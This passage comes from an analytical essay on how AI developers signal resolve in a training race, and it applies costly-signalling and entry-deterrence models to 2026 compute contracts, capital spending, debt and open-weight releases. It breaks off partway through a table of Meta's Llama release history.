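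The other possibility is that racing on would ruin an unresolved developer. In the general condition that Sawada and colleagues derive, an unresolved sender's loss from fighting must be larger than

(*F* / (1 − *F*)) × (value of the prize to the unresolved sender),

where *F* is the share of rivals that would stay away from a sender certain to fight. The penalty must be at least this large too. With *F* = 0.8, this is the threshold of 12.

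Their model gives both types the same cost of fighting, which makes the condition hard to meet here because a cost high enough to ruin the unresolved developer would also make the resolved one leave. In an actual race, the costs could differ. A developer that relies on borrowed money might go bankrupt if it had to keep up for three more years, while a competitor with a rich parent company could absorb the losses. A large penalty for leaving could then distinguish the two, because the indebted developer would fear both the penalty and the contest.

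### When the penalty is too small

This assumes that A can make the penalty as large as it likes. Sawada and colleagues argue that this assumption may be unrealistic, because studies of real crises have found little evidence of audience costs large enough to bind a leader. Investors and staff may forgive a developer that breaks its word, especially if it blames new safety findings.

Suppose the largest penalty A can arrange is 0.3. An unresolved developer will leave if B challenges, so whether it bluffs depends on how many rivals the signal deters. The signal now deters fewer, because B can't rule out a bluff. A rival that is sure of a contest expects to win half the time, so it challenges only if the position is worth more than twice the cost of the contest. At even odds that A is bluffing, the rival has an even chance of getting the position without a contest, so it challenges if the position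 is worth more than two thirds of that cost, a third of the earlier threshold. If rivals' valuations are spread evenly upwards from zero, the share that stays away also falls to a third of its earlier level, from 80% to about 27% (4 in 15).

An unresolved developer that bluffs then expects

(4/15) × 3 − (11/15) × 0.3 = 0.58.

This is better than 0, so the unresolved developer always bluffs. The resolved developer gets 4.87, and the average is 2.72, which is less than the 3.1 from burning money and slightly less than the 2.83 that A would average if it could send no signal. B learns nothing from the penalty, and unresolved developers often incur it. Contests are also more common, at 37% instead of 10%, because rivals that would have avoided a developer they knew to be resolved now test it.

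Fearon wondered why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his games does not hold in every real case. Limits on the size of the penalty are one explanation. Slantchev found another in his model of military mobilisation, which sinks costs and ties hands at the same time. Bluffing is also possible in that model.

A weak penalty is sometimes better than burned money. If A is very likely to be resolved, bluffs are rare, but under the burned-money option A nearly always has to spend the 2.4. In the example, the weak penalty becomes the better choice once A is more than about 65% likely to be resolved. If B initially thinks A is less than about 20% likely to be resolved, an unresolved developer will bluff only some of the time, because so many rivals would challenge it. A somewhat larger penalty then helps A by making bluffing rarer and the signal more believable. But where unresolved developers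 always bluff anyway, a slightly larger penalty only adds to their losses, so being able to commit to one can leave a developer worse off.

### Committing to a signalling rule

Sawada and colleagues propose a way to make burned money cheaper. A stays free to leave the race, but before it learns how resolved it will be, it commits to a public rule for how much it will spend once it knows.

Burned money normally has to be expensive because an unresolved developer could otherwise copy it. If the rule prevents copying, the two types' spending only has to differ by the smallest amount B would notice. Suppose that amount is 0.1. Under the rule, a resolved developer spends 0.1 and an unresolved one spends nothing, and B learns just as much as it would have from spending of 2.4.

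The rule also determines what the spending means, so it can lower the expected cost by having the less likely type spend. Suppose A is 90% likely to turn out resolved. If only an unresolved developer spends 0.1, the expected cost is 0.01, compared with 0.09 if only a resolved one does and 2.16 without a rule. Under the cheapest rule, spending reveals *low* resolve, so a rival that sees A spend should challenge. If A is less than 50% likely to be resolved, it is cheaper to have the resolved developer spend.

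These are the results for the whole example when half of developers are resolved:

| A's signal | Resolved developer gets | Unresolved developer gets | Average | Chance of a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.87 | 0.80 | 2.83 | 37% |
| Penalty of 0.3 for leaving | 4.87 | 0.58 | 2.72 | 37% |
| Burned money of 2.4 | 6.20 | 0 | 3.10 | 10% |
| Spending of 0.1 under a rule | 8.50 | 0 | 4.25 | 10% |
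| Penalty above 0.5 for leaving | 8.60 | 2.30 | 5.45 | 20% |

A large penalty is still best for A, but not for anyone who wants fewer contests. The rule is better than any penalty too weak to separate the types or lock them in, if the cheapest noticeable signal costs little enough.

Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce such a rule. They point to the American DEFCON system, which ties threat levels to preplanned alert measures. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara observed that the Soviets would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. A developer's board could similarly instruct an outside trustee to make a fixed public payment whenever an annual review found a certain level of funding for future training runs.

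This seems unlikely to work for a company in the middle of a race. Once A learns that it is unresolved, it has a strong reason to break the rule. Under the ordinary version, it would gain 2.3 by spending 0.1 to pose as resolved. Under the reversed version, it has to pay to announce its weakness, when staying quiet would be worth 2.4. The trustee would need to know how resolved A was, which depends largely on the owners' private intentions. The model also assumes that A adopts the rule before it learns its resolve, but an established developer probably has a fair idea already. A government writing alert procedures years before a crisis could use the idea more easily. Sawada and colleagues do not analyze the case where the sender can sometimes override its own rule, leaving it for later work.

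### Four kinds of signalling cost

Burned money is lost immediately, whatever the sender does next, while a penalty for retreat comes later and only if the sender retreats. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that this leaves two other combinations. What he calls an installment cost comes later whatever the sender does. What he calls a reducible cost is paid at once, but the sender can offset it later by doing what it said it would.

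CSET's brief *Decoding Intentions* gives AI examples of all four. The table adds an invented counterpart for a developer that wants to show it will keep racing.

| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example from CSET | Counterpart in a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | An expensive demonstration run that yields no usable model |
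| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays if it backs down | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | A contract that fines the developer for ending frontier training |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems | Fixed payments for electricity over ten years |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender offsets the cost by following through | Investment in more interpretable models | Chips bought in advance for the next training run |

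CSET's examples are nearly all about safety, testing and verification. A company that pays for interpretable models, whose workings people can examine, may show that it cares about understanding its systems. A rival can't infer from this that the company would keep training under pressure, and might even infer the opposite. In some of CSET's other examples, a government commits itself through a policy statement or a vote in an international body, and what it endorses could be either restraint or a national push for more capable AI.

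CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements for algorithms as sunk costs. If the law makes every developer pay for a licence, paying for one can't show which developers are resolved. The government that imposed the requirement might still show some resolve by accepting a burden on its own industry. CSET's general definition of a costly signal, as one whose sender loses something by backing down, fits tied hands much better than sunk costs, which the sender has lost whether or not it backs down.

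Most real signals combine several of these costs. Quek's example is American nuclear weapons in Europe, which Slantchev had suggested as a possible case of pure sunk costs. Quek puts the total cost of the special facilities for holding the weapons at European airbases at $384 million, but estimates that maintaining the weapons at a single base costs about $260 million a year. The construction is a sunk cost and the maintenance is an installment cost. A data centre has both costs, since its owner pays for the building once and for staff and electricity every year.

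Installment costs raise a difficulty that sunk costs don't, because the sender may stop paying. If developer A can cancel its electricity contract with a month's notice, B should count only the payments that A can't escape, plus whatever it thinks A will choose to pay. Quek therefore argues that some installment costs need tied hands to support them, such as a large cancellation fee. Installment costs can also be credible without that support if stopping would cost more than carrying on.

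A sender can offset a reducible cost in several ways. It may have covered part of the cost of fighting in advance. It may have made fighting less damaging, for example by building shelters for civilians. Or it may gain politically at home if an unpopular expense later proves justified. In October 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base in Cuba. Quek counts this as a reducible cost because it would have reduced the loss of life in a war without making the United States more likely to win. In his survey experiment, reducible costs were the only mechanism that made a threat more credible even when the cost was low.

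### Paying in advance to stay in the race

A supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds reducible costs to Fearon's game. If the sender can recover the full cost of its signal by fighting, it loses the money only if it backs down from a challenge or no rival challenges it.

In the worked example, a small reducible cost creates resolve and a larger one reveals it. Suppose A pays 1 in advance. If B challenges, an unresolved developer now loses 1 by leaving and 0.5 by racing on, so it races on. It expects

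0.8 × (3 − 1) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 1.5,

which is better than 0, so both types pay and both are locked in. But if the payment is 3, the unresolved developer would gain nothing even when B stayed away, and it would expect to lose 0.1 overall. It doesn't pay. The resolved developer does, because it expects 6.2 instead of 3. The changeover comes at a payment of about 2.9.

This assumes that a sender nobody challenges has wasted its money. That is often true of war supplies, but it seems wrong for chips. A developer that keeps its lead without a contest will still train models on its chips, so it loses their cost only if it leaves the race. The purchase then has the same effect on A's choices as a penalty for leaving, except that A has paid in advance. If A could recover the full cost by staying and nothing by leaving, any purchase above 0.5 would lock in both types, and B could not learn A's type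 from a purchase of any size.

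## Spending on computing capacity as a commitment

Chips keep some of their value when their owner leaves the race. Another company may buy or rent them, or the owner may use them to run models it has already trained. How firmly a purchase commits a developer to the race depends mostly on how much the chips are worth in these other uses. Economists worked out much of the theory of such commitments in the late 1970s, for established firms that build factories to keep competitors out of a market.

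### Capacity built to deter entrants

Existing firms can deter entry by having enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, as Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*. They can leave some of it idle until another firm enters. Capacity deters entry partly because it is irreversible, so building it commits a firm to the industry in advance.

A firm might not use its idle capacity once a competitor has arrived. Dixit (1979), a working paper that became *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* in 1980, studied how a firm's decisions before entry shape what a newcomer expects afterwards. In Dixit's model, as explained in the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a firm that has already paid for capacity pays only running costs to use it, but must also pay for extra capacity if it wants to produce more. Installed capacity therefore makes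 the firm a tougher competitor, but only up to the point where more output would reduce its own profit.

In an invented example, the market price is 120 minus total output, each unit of capacity costs 30, and running it costs nothing. A newcomer also pays 450 to set up. With no threat of entry, the established firm would build 45 units and earn 2,025. A newcomer facing 45 units would make about 56 after all its costs, so it would enter. If the established firm builds 48 units instead, the newcomer would lose 9 by entering, so it stays out, and the established firm still earns 2,016.

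Building 70 units would deter the newcomer no more than building 50, because the firm would leave the last 20 idle after entry. Using them would push the price down too far. If the newcomer's set-up cost were only 300, it would still make 100 against 50 units, so no amount of capacity would keep it out.

A developer that already has its chips can start a training run more cheaply than one that must first buy them. Its rivals' costs matter too, because many of them are already in the market. *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* finds that a newcomer that commits to a large capacity may drive out an established firm if that firm could save a large part of its fixed costs by leaving. A developer that rents all its computing capacity by the month may therefore be vulnerable to a rival that owns its data centres.

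Cabral and Ross (2007), in *Are Sunk Costs a Barrier to Entry?*, examined the newcomer's own spending. In their model, the established firm can raise its output to make the newcomer leave, and the newcomer then recovers whatever part of its entry cost it hasn't sunk. The less the newcomer can recover, the more the established firm must produce to drive it out, until sharing the market becomes more profitable. If both firms have the same running costs and entry is about as expensive as it can be while still worthwhile, the model's formulas imply that this happens when about 91% of the entry cost is sunk. Below that level, sinking a larger share only increases what the newcomer loses when it is driven out.

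Airlines are often treated as the standard example of an industry with low sunk costs, and established carriers have driven out many new ones. Archer Daniels Midland, by contrast, entered the market for the amino acid lysine in 1989 with a plant three times the size of the next largest in the world. Cabral and Ross describe how it used the excess capacity to persuade its rivals to join a price-fixing agreement, which American prosecutors later broke up. A developer that could resell its chips for half their price looks more like an airline, because it could recover much of what it spent on them.

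### What past spending changes

Consider a developer that has spent 100 on a data centre and needs another 40 to finish its next model. It can't get the 100 back by stopping. It can only sell or reuse what it has built, for a salvage value *S*. If *V* is the expected value of continuing and *C* is the cost still to come, it should continue when

*V* − *C* > *S*.

With *C* = 40 and *S* = 10, the developer continues if the prize is worth at least 50 (at exactly 50 it is indifferent). With *S* = 70, the prize must be worth at least 110. Neither threshold depends on the 100 already spent, so both would be unchanged if the developer had spent 1,000.

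Before it bought anything, the developer would have needed to expect a prize of at least 140 to go ahead. The purchase lowered that threshold by the part of the price it can't recover, which is 90 in the first case and 30 in the second. If bad news then reduces the expected prize to 80, the developer with the low salvage value carries on and the one with the high salvage value sells its equipment, although they spent the same amount. To judge how firmly A is committed, a rival needs to know what A's equipment would be worth in another use, which is much harder to find out than what A paid.

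Some executives break this rule and keep funding a failing project because stopping would mean admitting a mistake, so their past spending commits them more than it should.

A firm that invests under uncertainty also gives up the option to wait for news about its likely returns, and Pindyck counts this lost option as a sunk cost. A developer that buys computing capacity now, when it could have waited a year to see whether larger models still improved, has therefore shown somewhat more confidence than the price alone suggests.

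### Leaving the frontier without leaving the business

A developer that leaves the race can still sell access to its existing models. Suppose the data centre in the example would fetch 10 from a buyer outside AI but is worth 70 to the developer for serving existing customers. The developer will keep using it for AI unless the value of serving customers falls below 10, but will keep training frontier models only if the prize is worth at least 110. Owning the data centre therefore commits the developer to AI much more firmly than to the race.

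Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, seems able to switch between these uses. It runs all its workloads on a single pool of computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute, including $2.4 billion to serve customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic also reported that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so if it stopped training, it could probably sell much of the freed capacity quite soon.

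That income might not last, because customers can move to a competitor with a better model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If so, serving an ageing model might be worth 70 this year and 20 in three years. The developer would then have to keep training new models to protect the value of chips it had already bought.

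The hardware also ages. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the largest companies' capital spending, about 65% of technical infrastructure spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, went on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter of 2026. These generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. Older chips have kept some value so far. After Microsoft gave up servers it rented from Oracle, partly because the chips were a generation behind, an Oracle spokesperson said demand for earlier chips remained strong (The Indian Express, *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*). Oracle has an interest in saying so, but a shortage of computing capacity makes the claim plausible.

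Salvage value also depends on why the developer leaves the race. A developer that stops training during a boom because it fears what it is building can rent out its chips at a good price. If it leaves because few people want to pay for AI, its competitors will probably be selling chips too, so it will get little for its own. Heavy spending during a boom is therefore poor evidence that a developer would keep going after an alarming safety result.

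### What it costs to cancel

Headline figures for AI spending often combine commitments that are easy to escape with others that are nearly impossible to escape.

| Form of spending | What leaving costs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owned buildings and chips | The price paid, less the value of the best other use | Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Take-or-pay contract | The remaining minimum payment, less what the capacity can earn elsewhere | Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion with Amazon |
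| Lease | The remaining rent, less what a subtenant would pay | Meta's future leases on data centres in Louisiana and Texas |
| Debt | Nothing extra, because the borrower owes the money either way | Bonds that the largest technology companies issued in 2026 |
| Announced plan | Some reputation | OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 |

In a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays a minimum even if it doesn't use what it ordered. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud division by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract.

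If the developer in the example has promised the remaining 40 under a take-or-pay contract, it owes that money whether it continues or stops, so the 40 drops out of the decision just as the 100 did. The developer then continues if the prize is worth at least 10 instead of 50, or 70 instead of 110 with the higher salvage value. A developer can commit itself this way without owning any buildings. Still, Anthropic's promise to buy computing does not oblige it to train anything with that computing.

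Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so late delivery also delays payment. In a wider count, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the investor feed AIStockWire, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. AIStockWire also reports that Anthropic can end part of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver certain tranches.

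Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 10 November 2026, lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion mixes firm commitments with potential spending, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions against treating it as a fixed liability. Rather than use these totals, a rival would do better to count only the spending Anthropic can't get out of, then subtract what that capacity could earn without further training.

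A rival can attempt this for Anthropic because a company that plans to sell shares to the public must include its main contracts in a public filing. OpenAI has not made such a filing public. AIStockWire attributes $730.4 billion of signed contracts to OpenAI, but the cancellation terms for most of that amount are undisclosed. OpenAI may be as tightly bound as Anthropic, but its rivals have less evidence that it is.

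Contracts with customers can also discourage competitors. *Entry Deterrence and Predation* gives an example in which a seller's contract makes the buyer pay a penalty for switching. A newcomer must then undercut the seller by more to win the buyer, and the chance of entry falls from one half to one quarter. Anthropic lacks this protection. Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time, although it can't easily leave its suppliers.

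### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, by the Financial Times's count. In the third quarter of 2026 alone they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. He also tracked how their plans for the whole of 2026 changed during the year (in billions of dollars):

| Company | January | July | October |
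|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Only Microsoft made a cut between July and October, which it blamed on other companies delivering capacity late. At the end of September, Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion in future purchases and had $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. All four companies sell much more than frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft build partly for other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Their totals are therefore a better measure of the industry's growth than of any one company's determination to reach the frontier.

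OpenAI's plans for spending on compute have changed much faster than its contracts could. In February 2026, it told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion by 2030, and presented this as a moderation. A company presentation from July put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion, 43% more. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the second figure may include things that the first left out. Either way, a plan that can grow this much in five months could also shrink as much, and a rival should give it little weight until OpenAI has signed contracts that are costly to break.

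Microsoft has withdrawn from particular deals while expanding overall. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *逐步终止！美国科技巨头，大动作* (2026), it declined to renew a 2023 agreement to rent AI servers from Oracle and has been switching off that capacity in recent months. It also turned down an expansion in Texas worth tens of billions of dollars, withdrew from a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia and cancelled a British deal worth about $3 billion with the cloud company Nscale, where grid connection delays had pushed the expected power supply into the 2030s. Yet Microsoft has also committed more than $80 billion to renting computing from newer cloud companies, according to the same report.

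Most of these exits cost Microsoft little. The Oracle contract had run out, the letter of intent came before any full contract, and Microsoft is still honouring its existing agreement in Texas. This fits the salvage-value rule well, since Microsoft gave up capacity that was inexpensive to leave or had lost its value. A rival could fairly conclude that much of what companies announce is optional, but not that Microsoft was leaving the race.

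### Whether demand explains the spending

Companies might build this much computing capacity simply because customers will pay for it. If so, a developer with low resolve would spend almost as much as one with high resolve. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is resolved, and a resolved developer would certainly build a large data centre. If strong demand means that an unresolved developer would have a 90% chance of building one too, seeing A build it raises B's estimate from 50% to only 53%. In a slump, when an unresolved developer might have a 20% chance of building one, seeing A build it would raise B's estimate to 83%.

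There is plenty of evidence of demand for cloud computing. Google's cloud revenue grew 63% to $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. The cloud unit's backlog of contracted work nearly doubled in three months to more than $460 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. In October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified the company's spending as a response to a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Serving that market is a good reason for Amazon to build, regardless of what its rivals do.

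Meta's spending is harder to explain by existing customer orders, because it has no cloud business. In April 2026, it raised its spending plan to as much as $145 billion, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that he had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop. That looks more like a bet on reaching the frontier, and investors made it costly by marking down Meta's shares. But Meta's revenue had grown by 33%, and rising component prices accounted for part of the spending increase, so a rival can't attribute the whole sum to Meta's resolve.

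Incumbents in 38 chemical product industries rarely built excess capacity to keep entrants out, and AI developers mostly complain of having too little capacity. This counts against Spence's model, in which a firm deters entrants by holding idle capacity, but it doesn't rule out deterrence. In Dixit's model, the established firm builds more than it otherwise would and still uses all of it, so a full data centre could have been built both to meet demand and to deter rivals. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Kovenock and colleagues, 1995) found that idle capacity can reappear when firms compete on price.

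A rival could learn more from how A uses its computing capacity than from how much it buys. If A turns away paying customers to free chips for a training run, it gives up income, which a developer planning to leave the frontier would have little reason to do. Anthropic's filing provides some evidence of this kind, since research took most of its compute while customers were asking for more. Using the compute for research was also a sensible investment in products that Anthropic expected to sell, so it shows an intention to develop the next model but indicates much less about what Anthropic would do under heavy pressure from a rival.

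A finished data centre makes A's next training run cheaper, whatever A's motive for building it. B therefore has good reason to expect A to stay in the race, even though B may learn little about A's original resolve.

### Lenders and investors

Debt doesn't commit a solvent developer to the race, because the developer must repay it whether it stays or leaves. Debt can strongly affect that choice once the developer might go bankrupt. Suppose a developer could sell its assets for 70 and owes 60. If it left now, it would repay its lenders in full and keep 10 for its owners. If the owners instead put in another 40 and continued, the developer would have an even chance of ending up with 200 or nothing.

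Continuing is worth 100 − 40 = 60 overall, less than the 70 from leaving. But the owners expect

½ × (200 − 60) − 40 = 30,

so they prefer to continue. The lenders expect only 30 back instead of 60, so they want the developer to stop. The same debt makes leaving less attractive to the owners and more attractive to the lenders, and the outcome depends on who has control. If the developer must borrow the 40 and no one will lend it, it has to leave however resolved its owners are.

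The large companies have begun to depend more on borrowing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Italian news site LaC News24 (*Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*). Fitzgerald calculates that combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year at the four companies he examined, to $62 billion over twelve months. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. These companies still make large profits from other businesses, so their lenders are unlikely to force them out of the race soon.

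OpenAI is more exposed because it expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, and the $122 billion it raised in March could be gone by 2028, as CNA reported in *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put off selling shares to the public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. Some experts suspect that the company also worried about how the stock market would value its losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. A competitor that knows when OpenAI will need more money may hold out until then, even if it doesn't doubt Altman's resolve.

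Anthropic is better placed to wait, with $131 billion on hand by Zvi's reading of the prospectus. But Mint reports that Amazon has agreed to provide it with up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a set level of computing capacity. If Anthropic scaled back, it could lose this funding and still have contracts to pay.

Amazon has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and a supplier that owns part of its customer has less to gain by bankrupting it. Amazon can insist on the non-cancellable minimum, but if Anthropic wanted to leave the race, Amazon might accept a smaller payment or take back capacity that it could rent to somebody else. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem, since the other party to his bet could release him from it.

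Shareholders have both rewarded and punished higher spending. In April 2026, Alphabet and Meta both raised their spending plans, but Alphabet's shares rose by more than 6% and Meta's fell by about as much. Investors seemed to reward spending that already brought in cloud revenue. That revenue didn't prevent a fall in the autumn, when Alphabet's shares dropped by more than 12% on the first trading day after its third-quarter results, according to LaC News24. A fall like that makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares, but it can't by itself make a company stop. Anthropic's founders will largely keep control through a special class of share, as Zvi notes, so outside shareholders who wanted the company to leave the race could sell their shares but would struggle to force it out.

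## Releasing model weights as an irreversible act

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and copy, run and alter them for as long as they like. The developer can't take them back, whereas it could sell its chips if it left the race. Few, if any, of an AI company's public actions are harder to reverse, though it is less clear what releasing weights commits the company to.

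### What can and can't be undone

An open release might make the model permanently available, commit the developer to releasing its later models too, or rule out all developers stopping together. Only the model's availability is strictly irreversible.

Meta learned by accident that released weights are hard to take back. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026), Meta announced its Llama language model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers and officials who applied for them, but someone leaked them on 3 March. Meta at first tried to remove the copies, but in July it published the weights of Llama 2 itself. Licences don't restore much control either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

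Released weights stay public, but their effect on the race lasts only until somebody publishes a stronger model. People can run Llama 2 indefinitely, for example, but newer free models do the same work better.

Developers can change their release policy with every new model. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages, kept GPT-3 and its successors closed, and then published weights again in 2025. Releasing one model gives the people who download it no right to the next, though a developer could commit itself through an enforceable contract to publish every successor.

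Developers could still agree to a joint stop on training stronger models after a release, because a new frontier model needs a great deal of computing capacity that a downloaded file doesn't supply. But they couldn't withdraw the abilities that are already public, and people could keep adapting the released model. An agreement would also need more parties, because more people could continue development. How much harder this makes a joint stop depends on how far those people could advance beyond the released model.

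### Releasing a model and then quitting

Rivals can't conclude from a release of weights alone that the developer will train another model. A developer could release its best model and dismiss its training staff the next day, and the model would still work. A company leaving the race might even prefer to release its weights, because it would gain some goodwill from a model it no longer planned to sell.

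Release can still commit A indirectly, by destroying the extra income that A earned as the model's only seller. In an invented example, A has a closed model that would earn 70 if A stopped now. A successor would cost 40 to develop and earn 120, which would replace the old model's earnings. Continuing is therefore worth 120 − 40 = 80, only 10 more than stopping.

Suppose A publishes the old model. Other companies can now host it, so it earns A only 10. The successor has to compete with a free model, so it earns 90 instead of 120. Continuing is now worth 50 and stopping is worth 10. A is worse off than before, but its gain from continuing rises from 10 to 40. Publishing has the same effect as a low salvage value, because A can no longer earn much from what it has already built.

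The result depends on how much better the successor is than the released model. Let *N* be what the successor earns after the release. A continues only if *N* is above 50, and the release strengthens A's commitment only if *N* is above 60. If the free model is good enough for most customers and *N* falls to 45, the release makes A quit a race it would otherwise have stayed in.

The example also assumes that no comparable model was already free. If one was, A's closed model would not have earned 70, so A would lose little by publishing it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rise to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. If they are right, free models add to the pressure to keep training, even on developers that have never published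 any weights.

### Other products and loyal users

Some companies can afford to give models away because they sell something else. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in his 2024 case for open models that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model" (quoted in Jamison and Yu, *Competing for the Future of AI*, 2026). Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025).

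Meta's advertising business gives it a lasting interest in good free models, but Meta doesn't have to make them. If a competitor's free model suited its products, Meta could stop training its own and still sell advertising. Meta once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny", according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). A company that dislikes depending on others has a reason to keep training models, but it had that reason before it released any. Because a company like Meta loses less by releasing weights, the release is also weaker evidence of its resolve.

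Users may also come to expect successors to a released model. By August 2025, developers had shared about 140,000 models derived from Llama and 160,000 derived from Qwen, by AI Frontiers' count. People who have built products on a model family want it to improve, and they might impose an audience cost on a company that abandoned it. That cost is probably small, because they keep the model they have and can move to another free one. Useful open models also don't have to be at the frontier, so a company could satisfy many of these users with a small model that runs on a laptop.

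### Why developers publish their weights

Jamison and Yu tried to measure what developers gain from openness. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on its weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and ease of running, and counted how many developers built on it each month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

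The more open a model was, the more developers it attracted, but this effect was weaker for better models. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the coefficients imply that the effect disappears at about 0.43. The median observation was at 0.17 and the highest at 0.575, so for the strongest models greater openness was associated with less adoption. In 62 pairs of successive models, a hundred more developers building on one model was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality of the next, though this estimate is statistically weak.

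They then assumed that each owner had opened its model to the point where a little more openness would cost as much as it brought in, counting both present and future returns. Their preliminary estimates suggest that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. The rest has to come from future models, which improve because developers who use the current one find its faults and publish data and methods that its owner can borrow.

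If this is right, release resembles what Quek called a reducible cost, which the sender incurs at once and offsets by following through. Suppose a release costs 10, brings in 4 immediately and adds 9 to the value of the successor model. A developer that trains the successor gains 3 and one that quits loses 6, so only a developer that means to continue would publish. But a failing developer whose model has few customers might lose only 2 by publishing it, and so could imitate the signal.

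The estimate needs caution because Jamison and Yu inferred the costs of openness rather than observing them. To do so, they set the immediate value of each adopter at 2.5, in the model's own units. Their next step put that value at about 0.03, and attempts to make the two figures agree were unstable. When they started from 1 or 5 instead, the estimates changed greatly in size, although future value remained the larger part. The method also assumes that owners pursue profit and choose well. If Meta published weights partly to hurt a competitor or to please a government, the estimates could include that motive as expected future income.

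Xu and colleagues show why a developer can choose openness even when it intends to let customers leave. In their setup, a deployer adapts an incumbent developer's model for users, and an entrant offers a competing model in the second period. Experience with the incumbent's model makes it cheaper for the deployer to keep adapting that model, but whatever the incumbent makes public can also help the deployer switch to the entrant.

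When experience matters little, the incumbent can't profitably keep the deployer, so it chooses full openness and a high fee to earn what it can before the deployer switches. When experience matters more, it still charges a high fee but restricts openness to keep the deployer from switching. When experience matters a great deal, the deployer will have learned too much about the incumbent's model to want another by the time it could switch, so the incumbent chooses a lower fee and more openness, though not full openness.

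Full openness is therefore the choice of an incumbent that expects to lose its customer, and a rival that took it as proof that the incumbent can keep competing would be mistaken. The model holds the quality of the underlying AI models fixed, so it can't show whether the incumbent would leave the race. Its definition of openness also includes documentation and tools as well as weights.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, consider a developer that gives up direct revenue by opening its model but gains reputation. As the model's initial performance rises, the developer generally prefers to keep it closed, because a strong model can earn a lot from subscriptions and licences. This implies that developers will release their models while they are behind and stop when they catch up.

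### Meta's release record

Meta's policy has changed more often than that prediction would suggest:

| Date | Model | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Approved applicants, until the leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open |
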